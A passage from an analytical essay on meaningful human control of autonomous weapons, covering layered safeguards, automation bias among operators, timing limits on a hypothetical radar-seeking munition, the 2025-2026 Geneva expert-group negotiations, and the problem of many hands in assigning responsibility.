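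Norman adds that dedicated workers will bypass a safety measure that stops them from getting the job done, for example by propping open a locked door. A launch crew under pressure to clear a path for aircraft has an obvious motive to bypass safety measures too.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given good reasons to think carefully about guard numbers, but hadn't shown that more guards would fail to improve security. Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with a guard who is 75% effective and takes 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joins. Bunn changed this to a proportional loss, so that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. Working out the combined effectiveness for up to six guards gives these results:

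| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. In the mildest version, the sixth guard is only a waste of money. Bunn finds the proportional loss more plausible because many facilities worldwide employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't expect a sixth to make the force useless. But he also says that no public data show how strong these effects are.

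He also gives reasons why people might be more effective when they work with others. Some American guards said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might be more willing to fight. More guards also make it possible to require two people for any task in which a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Similarly, a legal adviser may find it easier to refuse a general if a colleague has reached the same conclusion.

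Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force to test Sagan's hypotheses. Insiders made adding guards backfire, partly because the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as the force grew. Shirking wasted resources and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. The model assumes these mechanisms exist, so it can show only what they would do.

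To be safe, someone assessing a weapon shouldn't count an extra checker as extra protection before finding out how the existing checkers responded to it.

### Reason's layers and the Black Hawk shootdown

Many safety specialists picture combined controls as slices of Swiss cheese, following the psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a layer of defence, such as training, a procedure or an alarm, and its holes are weaknesses that open, close and move. A hazard gets through only when holes in every slice line up. The picture helps investigators look beyond the last person who made a mistake, who is often only the last layer of defence.

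The main criticism of Reason's Swiss cheese model is that it doesn't specify what the holes are or why they line up. An investigator can always draw holes in the right places after an accident, but can't use the picture to predict one. The picture also encourages people to assume that the holes move independently and that another slice always helps. Reason blamed decisions by managers and designers for weaknesses in several layers at once, so his theory allows for common causes better than the drawing does. Shappell and Wiegmann later sorted the failures into 19 categories so that investigators would know what to look for. The categories help an assessor name the holes, but the assessor still has to find out how often they line up.

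The US General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reviewed a case in which every layer failed. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) concerns two American F-15 fighters that shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Several safeguards should have prevented this:

- The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that monitored the area, knew the helicopters were there. The fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but the crew didn't tell them about the helicopters.
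- The pilots queried the helicopters electronically and couldn't get a consistent reply. A later Air Force analysis could not establish why.
- Each pilot flew past once to look, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings, and the lead pilot took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds.
- The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm this. The wingman answered "Tally two", by which he later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The accident board thought the lead pilot had reasonably taken it as confirmation that they were Iraqi.
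- An officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the engagement, but the pilots didn't report the unknown aircraft to him as their orders required.

These checks were not independent. The fighters were supposed to be the first aircraft in the area each day, and the daily flying orders did not list the helicopters' flight times. Pilots who expect no friendly aircraft will probably take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, and then see an enemy when they look. The wingman's answer added nothing to what the lead pilot had seen, though the lead pilot apparently thought it did.

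An Air Force official said there were more than 130 separate mistakes. If they had all been independent and necessary for the shootdown, it would have been almost impossible. More likely, many had common causes or made no difference.

The operation had flown over 50,000 hours without a major accident. That record was weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because fighter pilots can rarely have met friendly helicopters they didn't know about during those hours. Likewise, a type of munition may hit radars in empty desert for years without anyone learning whether its checks would work near a town.

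### Evidence on double-checking

Hospitals are a useful comparison because they often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies comparing the two didn't define or measure independent checking, so the review can't show that an independent second check is useless.

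Some results favour double-checking. The same paper reports that it was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey in Ethiopia, found more errors among anaesthetists who didn't always double-check and cites an American trial in which double-checked doses had fewer errors. But the Ethiopian anaesthetists reported their own errors, and people who check more may also be more careful in other ways.

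The form often doesn't match what staff actually do. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes second checks that range from independent verification to confirming what a colleague has just said. Nurses also skip the check when someone interrupts them, when no second nurse is free, or when they think the risk is low. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff had to detect or avoid 8 planted errors and hazards. They detected or avoided a median of 6 with little help from the formal double-check procedure, since they carried out a median of only 1 of its 7 items.

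A second signature on a strike order is poor evidence of an independent check, because the second person may have already known the first person's conclusion. The assessor needs to know whether the second person judged the strike before hearing that conclusion.

### People who check a machine's advice

For many weapons, the last check is a person reviewing what software recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such recommendations, can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission).

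Direct evidence about soldiers is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They had 7 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, and then usually received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer.

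In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were clearly less susceptible to wrong advice, but the experiment can't show that their training was the reason.

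The cadets' result is encouraging, but probably better than an army should expect in combat. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance. An operator whose screen already displays "target found" doesn't get that protection. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, which matter most for the radar munition, because its operator sees only status messages and may take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

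The experiment also shows how a mistake in one check can weaken others. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after advice from a source described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the source was described as still being tested. Trusting the tested source more is sensible if the description is true, but if a tester overstates how well a sensor performed, the operator will question it less.

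Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a munition picks a wrongful target in 10% of its attacks and an alert operator stops 60% of those, so 4% of attacks still go ahead against a wrongful target. A better sensor cuts the munition's errors to 2%, but the operator now expects it to be right and stops only 20% of them. Wrongful attacks fall to 1.6%, but that is twice the 0.8% the army would get if the operator stayed as alert as before.

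The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Designers should therefore make breaking off an attack at least as easy as letting it continue.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Professional operators may therefore do better than most experiments suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, concludes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias is unsettled and may depend on the task.

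### Which structure a weapon programme has

In most weapon programmes, some controls probably depend on earlier ones and others share the same assumptions. The radar munition's reviewer, commander and operator all ultimately rely on the tester's report, so an error in it may get past every later check. The Patriot crew in 2003 likewise had little basis for questioning the computer's identification. Some checks are independent, such as an analyst watching the target through a separate drone, and they deserve much more weight than another signature on the same report.

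Software may increase the dependence, because an error in one program can affect everyone who relies on it. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, performed about as well with 20 people as a 2003 targeting cell did with over 2,000. However, the larger staff did not all check targets independently, and some of them may only have added steps to the process.

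No public data exist on how often the successive checks in any weapon programme catch wrongful attacks, or how often they fail together. Any figure for their combined protection therefore relies on guesswork for its most important part.

An army could collect the data in exercises. Bunn recommended something similar for nuclear guards. Their facilities already held mock attacks, and Bunn wanted teams independent of the guard force to design them. For a weapon, the organisers would plant wrongful targets among lawful ones and record who caught each one. After someone stopped an attack, they would also need to let the remaining checkers continue, to learn whether the others would have caught it.

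In 100 planted cases, four checkers with 60% catch rates should jointly miss about 3 if they are independent and about 20 if they share the assumption. Results for just two of the checkers would also help, since they should jointly miss about 16 cases if they are independent and about 25 if they share the assumption. Confirming a very low miss rate takes far more cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrongful attacks get through, the army would need about 3,000 planted cases with no joint misses. The organisers also have to plant cases that contradict the army's assumptions, which is hard if the organisers share those assumptions.

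Bunn's other useful point is that a guard force's effectiveness depends on the threat. Twenty guards may be ample against three attackers and inadequate against a larger force. An assessor should similarly estimate each kind of wrongful attack separately. These figures for the radar munition assume that the three checks are independent within each row:

| Wrongful attack | Signal library prevents it | Commander's choice of area prevents it | Operator breaks it off | All three fail |
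|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a weather radar | 80% | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| On a building that reflects radar pulses | 10% | 20% | 10% | 65% |
| On a military radar beside a clinic | 0% | 50% | 30% | 35% |

The failure rate is 7% for weather radars and 65% for buildings. If the three kinds of attack were equally common, the average would be about 36%, which would obscure that difference. Adding signals to the library would not help protect the clinic. Keeping the munition out of towns would probably prevent most of the second kind of attack.

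### What a low miss rate leaves out

Suppose the army gets every figure in the last column below 1%. At noon, the government agrees to a ceasefire while the munition is in the air with its radio link jammed. The munition finds a real military radar and dives at it, as the commander wanted that morning.

An assessor could add ceasefires, and any other change somebody has thought of, to the table as further kinds of wrongful attack. But the tracking condition also requires the system to respond to relevant human reasons that nobody listed beforehand. Some changes also wouldn't make an attack wrongful. For example, the commander might learn that the radar's crew want to surrender it intact, and decide to capture it for its codes. If the munition destroys the empty radar before anyone can recall it, the attack may break no law and hurt no one, and an assessor who counts only wrongful attacks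 will record no error.

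## Deciding whether the last human decision needs a minimum of its own

A ceasefire may begin while a munition is still acting on a decision its commander made that morning. Even excellent work by the designers, testers and lawyers could not stop the attack at that point. An assessor therefore has to decide whether strong human control early in a weapon's life can make up for weak control at the time of attack, or whether the last human decision must meet a minimum standard of its own.

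Roorda calls the last human decision central. For the radar munition, that decision comes at launch if the enemy is jamming the link. If the link works, it comes at the operator's last chance to order the munition to break off.

People have different requirements for the last human decision. Some want a person to decide on each target shortly before the weapon strikes it. Others want a person to control the effects of each attack, which might be possible through limits set hours earlier.

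### The case for a decision close to the attack

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process, and that a human must make a considered and informed decision before taking a life. Drawing on the idea of due process, he argued that the accused in a trial is entitled to have a person consider the case even if a machine could reach the right verdict, and that killing someone without such consideration is arbitrary. Since the person has to consider each target in its particular circumstances, the decision must come shortly before each attack.

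The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro helped to found, proposed conditions that an assessor can check. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to any change since the attack was planned. They must also take an active part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to abort. The radar munition's operator sees only a position and a status message, and so fails at least the first condition.

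Article 36 insists on control over individual attacks for a legal reason. Humanitarian law attaches many of its duties to an "attack" but doesn't fix how large an attack can be. If an army could treat a week of strikes by a hundred munitions as one attack, a commander's single judgement on the first morning would cover all of them. The law would then require much less, although no state had agreed to change it. Roff and Moyes want human legal judgement at the tactical level partly to prevent this.

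Another argument is that proportionality and precautions depend on facts that don't exist when engineers design or test a weapon, and may not exist at launch either. Suppose the army launches the radar munition at noon, after a drone has found no civilians near the radar's probable location. At 12:40 a civilian bus with 30 passengers breaks down beside the radar. At 12:55 the radar starts transmitting and the munition dives at it. The tester's error rate was accurate, the lawyer's advice was sound and the commander's count of civilians was correct at noon, but none of the three people could have considered a bus that arrived after the launch.

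Even with the bus there, the strike might be lawful if the radar was about to guide missiles at a crowded transport aircraft. But somebody would have to weigh the harm to the bus passengers against the danger to the aircraft, and nobody could have done that at noon because the bus was not there yet.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the munition has no camera and the enemy is jamming its link, a civilian bus near the target may never become apparent to anyone who could stop the attack. The army might then claim that it met the duty because it couldn't see the bus. The separate duty to take all feasible precautions counts against that claim, since the army chose a munition without a camera, but what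 was feasible is open to argument.

### Shells, missiles and limits on the search

A bus can also arrive at the target while an older weapon is in flight. An artillery shell may be in the air for about a minute, and some cruise missiles fly for more than an hour. Yet few people conclude that artillery is outside human control. If control always required a decision at the moment of impact, armies would have to give up most weapons that act at a distance.

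How much the delay matters depends on how fast the facts change. Suppose somebody checks the surroundings of a radar at launch and finds no civilians, and that civilian vehicles then stop there at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−rt)

With invented rates of one vehicle every 100 hours in the desert and one every 4 hours in a town, the chances are:

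| Time since the check | Desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (a shell) | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 15 minutes (a short search) | 0.25% | 6% |
| 2 hours (the munition's full search) | 2% | 39% |

A two-hour search in the desert is safer in this respect than a 15-minute search in the town. A cruise missile that flew for two hours to a fixed point in the town would carry the same 39% risk as the munition, even though people had chosen its exact target. This part of the problem therefore comes from time and place rather than autonomy.

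But the table's comparison holds only if somebody checked the right place. The gunner and the missile planner know where their weapons will land, so they can look there first. The munition's commander knows only that it will strike a radar somewhere within an area of 400 square kilometres. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegation in Geneva argued during a debate about the definition that who determines the target matters more than exactly when the engagement happens, because people who have picked out a specific target have already made the critical judgement. That argument supports the comparison with artillery when the target is a fixed compound, but not when the munition finds its own radar.

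Defenders of earlier control answer that commanders can restrict the weapon until it no longer matters which radar it finds. Researchers at the Hamburg University of Technology argue that control can be meaningful without anyone supervising the attack as it happens. In some cases, such supervision may also be impossible. In the final week of the Geneva talks, delegates discussed wording under which people would have kept the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a human to intervene meaningfully, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

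The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants much stricter rules than Singapore does, accepts part of this. At the same meeting, its delegate said that humanitarian law requires humans to control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The two still disagree about how much a commander must be able to do, but neither thinks an operator must steer every weapon until it hits.

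The GGE on LAWS, the Geneva expert group, listed several limits on use in its draft of December 2025. Each protects a different judgement, as the radar munition shows:

| Limit on use | What it helps to keep valid | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | The judgement that the object is military | The bus parks next to a real radar |
| Duration | The latest information about civilians | The bus arrives a minute after launch |
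| Geographical area | The estimate of who lives and travels there | The enemy moves a radar to the area's only village |
| Number of engagements | The balance between civilian harm and military advantage | The first strike is the wrongful one |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | The decision to attack, if circumstances change | Nobody learns of the change, or the order arrives too late |

The limit on types of target protects less than it may seem to. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can lose their military character before the strike. A civilian bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the afternoon, whereas a military radar normally remains one. An early judgement that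 the radar is a military target is therefore likely to stay correct, but a judgement about who is standing beside it may be wrong within an hour.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously risk violating the law, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Even strict limits on an attack's area and duration can't make a soldier's status as stable as a radar's. The case for requiring a human decision close to the attack is therefore much stronger for weapons that target people.

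### What operators do in fast systems

Requiring a human to approve every strike would achieve little if that person couldn't judge the strike. Air-defence crews provide the best evidence on this, because they have worked with highly automated weapons for decades.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts used public sources to catalogue automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems, and examined several disasters, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They found that operators had gradually changed from active controllers into supervisors of a machine that detects, tracks and ranks threats. In a specific engagement, the operator may do little except approve or veto what the system proposes, often within seconds.

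Bode and Watts think operators need to understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's proposals instead of just trusting them. They conclude that operators often lack these things. They also argue that armed forces have come to treat this reduced role as normal without anyone openly deciding that it was good enough. A state that defends a new weapon by comparing it with existing air defence may therefore be relying on a low standard.

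Bode and Watts's method can't show how often operators fail, because they chose cases where something had gone wrong, and an operator who rightly refuses to fire rarely leaves a public record. One of their cases also complicates the claim that people trust machines too much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress misread it and reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might.

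Better training and clearer screens might help with such errors, but the political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts they would solve the main problem. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), she argues that operators inside a fast digital system become part of it. They see people as the system classifies them and have to work at its speed. Moral judgement takes time and a willingness to doubt whether to act at all, so these operators gradually lose the capacity for it.

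Schwarz's argument is philosophical, and she doesn't measure the loss. The West Point cadets who resisted most wrong advice in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues give some reason to be less pessimistic, but they were classifying pictures of aircraft. Deciding whether to destroy a radar with a bus beside it is a different kind of task, so the cadets' good results are weak evidence of how well people would make that decision.

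If Schwarz is right, requiring a last-second approval could even do harm, because planners who wrongly believe that an operator will catch their mistakes may accept a larger search area. A useful minimum must therefore specify what the person making the last decision needs to be able to know and do.

### Requirements that change with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who object to a single formula for every weapon, adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

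1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets without human involvement after activation.

Rules would then set the level for each combination of weapon and use, based on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works. A defence against incoming shells might operate at level 4, because it must react fast and fires at objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the higher levels of human control by default. States would agree on exceptions, and an army that wanted less control would have to justify it.

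The scale is useful but somewhat crude. While its link works, the radar munition appears to be at level 4, since the operator can order it to break off, but the operator can't see what it is about to hit. An operator watching live video of the radar would have far more control but still be at level 4. If the enemy jams the link mid-mission, the munition drops to level 5, so the army should assess it at level 5 unless it can rule out jamming.

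Kwik's framework focuses on what the commander must do before using the weapon. The commander needs awareness of the weapon and the situation to predict the effects. If the predicted effects are unacceptable, the commander can choose or configure the weapon differently, which Kwik calls weaponeering, or restrict where and when it operates, which he calls context control. The commander then has to answer for the result. A decision near the moment of impact is only one of the possible ways to control the effects.

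This approach suits weapons that nobody can supervise in flight. It also depends heavily on prediction, and an accurate prediction doesn't make an attack acceptable. The commander might correctly predict a 39% chance that a civilian vehicle will stop beside the radar. Kwik's framework shows what the commander can change, but someone still has to decide how low the risk must be.

### A minimum for the radar munition

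There is a convincing case for setting a minimum for the last human decision, but not for requiring that decision to come seconds before impact in every attack. Whoever makes it should know enough about the particular attack to judge it, and be free to refuse. They should also have good reason to expect that the facts justifying the attack will hold until the weapon stops searching. If they have no such reason, someone must be able to learn that the facts have changed and stop the weapon in time.

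Earlier contributions can make this minimum easier to meet. A tester who has measured the sensor's errors saves the commander from guessing them, and a designer who builds in a time limit reduces how far ahead the commander must predict. But testing cannot supply information about a bus that arrives on the day of the attack. The minimum is not met unless someone considers the particular attack, however good the earlier work was.

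The decision to launch the munition could meet this minimum in an empty desert. A recent reconnaissance flight found no civilians, few vehicles pass through, and the commander understands the sensor. Even if the link is jammed, the commander's judgement is unlikely to become outdated.

A two-hour search in the town would not meet the standard, but the army could reduce the risk by having an analyst watch the radar's surroundings through a drone, by shortening the search, or by doing both. If the chain of warnings described earlier works 59% of the time, the chance that a civilian vehicle arrives during the two hours and the warning fails is about 16% (0.39 × 0.41). A 15-minute search without the drone watch has a 6% chance of an arrival. With the watch, the chance of an arrival and a failed warning falls to about 2.5%. These figures cover only new arrivals. The people who live there and the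 sensor's mistakes among buildings are reason enough to keep this munition away from the town.

A shorter search also makes the munition less effective. If the enemy switches a radar on at random about once an hour, a two-hour search has an 86% chance of detecting it and a 15-minute search only 22%. The army could launch several munitions one after another, with a fresh check before each, but that would cost more and warn the enemy.

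Jamming creates a harder choice about what the munition should do when it loses its link. It could destroy itself over empty ground, so that it never searches without supervision, but then the enemy could defeat it by jamming. If it keeps searching, it still works under jamming, but nobody can call it off. A sensible compromise might be to let it continue only in areas where the commander's judgement at launch would have been good enough without a link. The requirement writer should settle this before the engineers design the munition, because operators can only choose behaviours that the engineers have built in.

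### What the Geneva texts require

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair of the Geneva expert group asked states in 2025 whether people must always exercise control while a weapon selects and engages its targets, or whether, for some systems, they could exercise it indirectly beforehand.

The December 2025 draft text from the GGE on LAWS leaves open whether the last human decision needs a minimum of its own. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle", which gives weight to early human contributions. It also prohibits using a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects in attack as humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations and that those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. The draft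 doesn't specify how long before the strike the human assessment may be made.

Under one of its safeguards, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. The "and/or" weakens this safeguard, because a radar munition that nobody can recall but that destroys itself after two hours would apparently satisfy it. Self-destruction would keep the munition from being left behind unexploded, but it wouldn't protect the passengers on the bus during those two hours.

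The Chair circulated a draft report in July 2026, and states negotiated it from 31 August. They finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the Chair had stopped the clock, so the official date of adoption is 4 September.

The final report keeps the requirement of human control and judgement, restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law, and measures on accountability. When he presented it the following week, the Chair said it also specifies how people exercise control and contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Some changes date from the last days of negotiation, others from before July:

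| Provision in the December 2025 text | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control over use | Survived as "control and human judgement" |
| Compliance with international law in general | Narrowed to the law that applies in armed conflict; Human Rights Watch describes this as humanitarian law only |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Deleted |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself | Apparently survived in some form, since Türkiye recorded its reading of the provision hours before adoption |
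| Use against military objects only | Already missing from the July draft |
| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that can't comply with the law | Missing from the draft of 3 September |
| Legal review of weapons | Survived; Türkiye reads it as applying according to each state's own obligations |
| Measures to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | Changed on 3 September to require only that people can understand them |

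The last change weakens a safeguard against the knowledge gap between designers and commanders. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the Chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true, but the new wording has the same weakness as "in a position to understand" in the tracing condition.

Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These terms were absent from the December text, but drafters had added them by July, and the ICRC considered such requirements essential to making human control meaningful. Removing them directly affects the last decision, because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unreliable weapon. Dropping the references to design and development weakens the text's support for the earliest contributions. The negotiators did not make up for weaker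 control at one stage by strengthening it at another.

Delegations cared about the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate argued that the old phrase could be read as requiring continuing human control over the weapon's operation. Israel said people might also exercise judgement through the design, operating limits, mission plan and decision to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom also supported the new order, and warned that focusing on responsibility at a single point in the life cycle could miss other important controls. Bangladesh feared that a reference to indirect control would let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

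States also disagreed about whether the limits on use were compulsory. Canada didn't regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and wanted states to choose among them according to the circumstances. The ICRC had already argued that all of them were necessary, though the details would vary by weapon. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that two of the measures only required users to be *able* to do certain things. The ICRC also joined several states in asking the drafters to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which was missing from the Chair's latest wording.

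On the evening of the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgement" created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct human control in every phase of use, according to the United Nations transcript. On this reading, the munition may fly on without supervision as long as it stays within parameters a human has authorised. Russia went further the following week. Its delegate agreed that human control was important for complying with the law, but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves and that he saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions.

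A US Defense Department directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't fix a level, and American officials have long argued that the right one depends on the weapon and its use. In Geneva, the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Flexibility is reasonable because air defence at sea and a search over a town need different controls. But an assessor can't test a weapon against the directive's requirement until someone specifies what is appropriate for that weapon.

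Austria took the opposite view, that humans must always remain in control. On 3 September, the Austrian and Brazilian delegates regretted the loss of the paragraph on manufacturing. The Chair had removed it because some states rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. It still wanted the report to serve as the basis for negotiating a treaty.

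The Review Conference in November 2026 extended the experts' talks by two years without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The experts may still recommend that the result become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a United Nations resolution the month before.

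The convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Israel, Russia and the United States still opposed a binding instrument in August, according to Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026). For at least the next two years, an army that buys the radar munition will probably have to decide for itself how long the munition may search and how recently someone must have checked the area for civilians.

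## Deciding who is responsible when every share is small

If an army decides for itself how long a munition is allowed to search, it may choose badly, and a strike may kill people who should have been safe. Someone then has to determine who is responsible. Control matters here only as a ground for blame, and if six people each had a little control, perhaps none of them had enough to be blamed.

### Many hands

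The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015), in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, define the problem more narrowly. It arises when one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any individual. They also separate several meanings of responsibility, including deserving blame, having to explain oneself and having to pay compensation. One can apply without the others, as when a state has to compensate a family even though no soldier or engineer deserves blame.

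Blame usually requires at least four things, and each can be missing for everyone who worked on the radar munition:

| Blame requires that the person | How it can fail for every contributor |
|---|---|
| helped to cause the harm | Each can say that a colleague would have signed instead |
| knew, or should have known, the risk | As with the programmers and commanders discussed earlier, each knows only part of it |
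| could have acted differently | The tester couldn't bar the munition, and the operator couldn't reach it |
| did something wrong | Each did the job as described, and nobody's job included comparing the trial site with the target area |

Thompson thinks people accept such excuses too easily. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he considers the plea "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". That other person could make the same plea, so if it excused anyone, nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is no excuse either if it is deliberate or negligent. A senior official can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

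Thompson finds that a large organisation can do more harm than its members are together responsible for. This may be less puzzling than it seems, because *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (2018) rejects the idea that a certain amount of moral responsibility must be preserved. An investigator therefore can't infer from the number of dead that there must be enough blame to match.

### Three reviewers who would all refuse

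Suppose three reviewers decide whether the army may use the munition on a mission. The rules allow it if the munition recognizes radars reliably, the area is clear of civilians and the operator can abort. All three reviewers accept the rules, but each thinks a different requirement isn't met.

| | Recognition is reliable | Area is clear | Operator can abort | Should the army deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
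| Engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intelligence analyst | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Communications officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The approval form covers only the three premises. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the army deploys a munition that every reviewer would have refused.

This example takes its structure from Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on what Pettit called the discursive dilemma, though legal scholars had already described something similar. In *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, Duijf (2018) retells a version in which a university committee gives tenure to a candidate whom all its members consider unqualified. Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that similar conflicts can arise under any procedure that meets a few intuitive constraints, such as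 treating all voters alike.

A complete file of approvals can therefore conceal the fact that nobody approves of the whole. The vote in this example was also flawed because, on each question, the majority overruled the person who knew most about it. If the army had let the engineer decide about recognition, the analyst about the area and the communications officer about the link, the munition would have been rejected on all three questions.

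Approval in parts has advantages too. Suppose each reviewer judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent (invented figures):

| Procedure | Approves a mission that meets all three requirements | Approves a mission that fails one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each premise | 72% | 8.3% |
| Majority vote on the whole | 52% | 4.5% |
| Unanimous vote on the whole | 13% | 0.2% |

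When reviewers vote on each premise, they approve many more sound missions but also almost twice as many unsound ones. Which procedure is best depends on how bad it would be to reject a sound mission or approve an unsound one. An easy improvement is to keep the votes on the premises, add the question "Would you deploy?", and require the reviewers to discuss the mission if most of them answer no. With these figures, they would have to discuss about a fifth of sound missions.

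### Whether responsibility can disappear

Suppose all three objections were correct. The munition mistakes a weather radar for a military one, two technicians are working at the station, and the operator can't abort because the enemy is jamming the link. Both technicians die, but they would have lived if any one of the three premises had been true.

Pettit argues that if every member of a group opposed its decision, none of them can be held responsible for it. He would hold the group itself responsible, because otherwise people could use groups to do things for which nobody would be held responsible.

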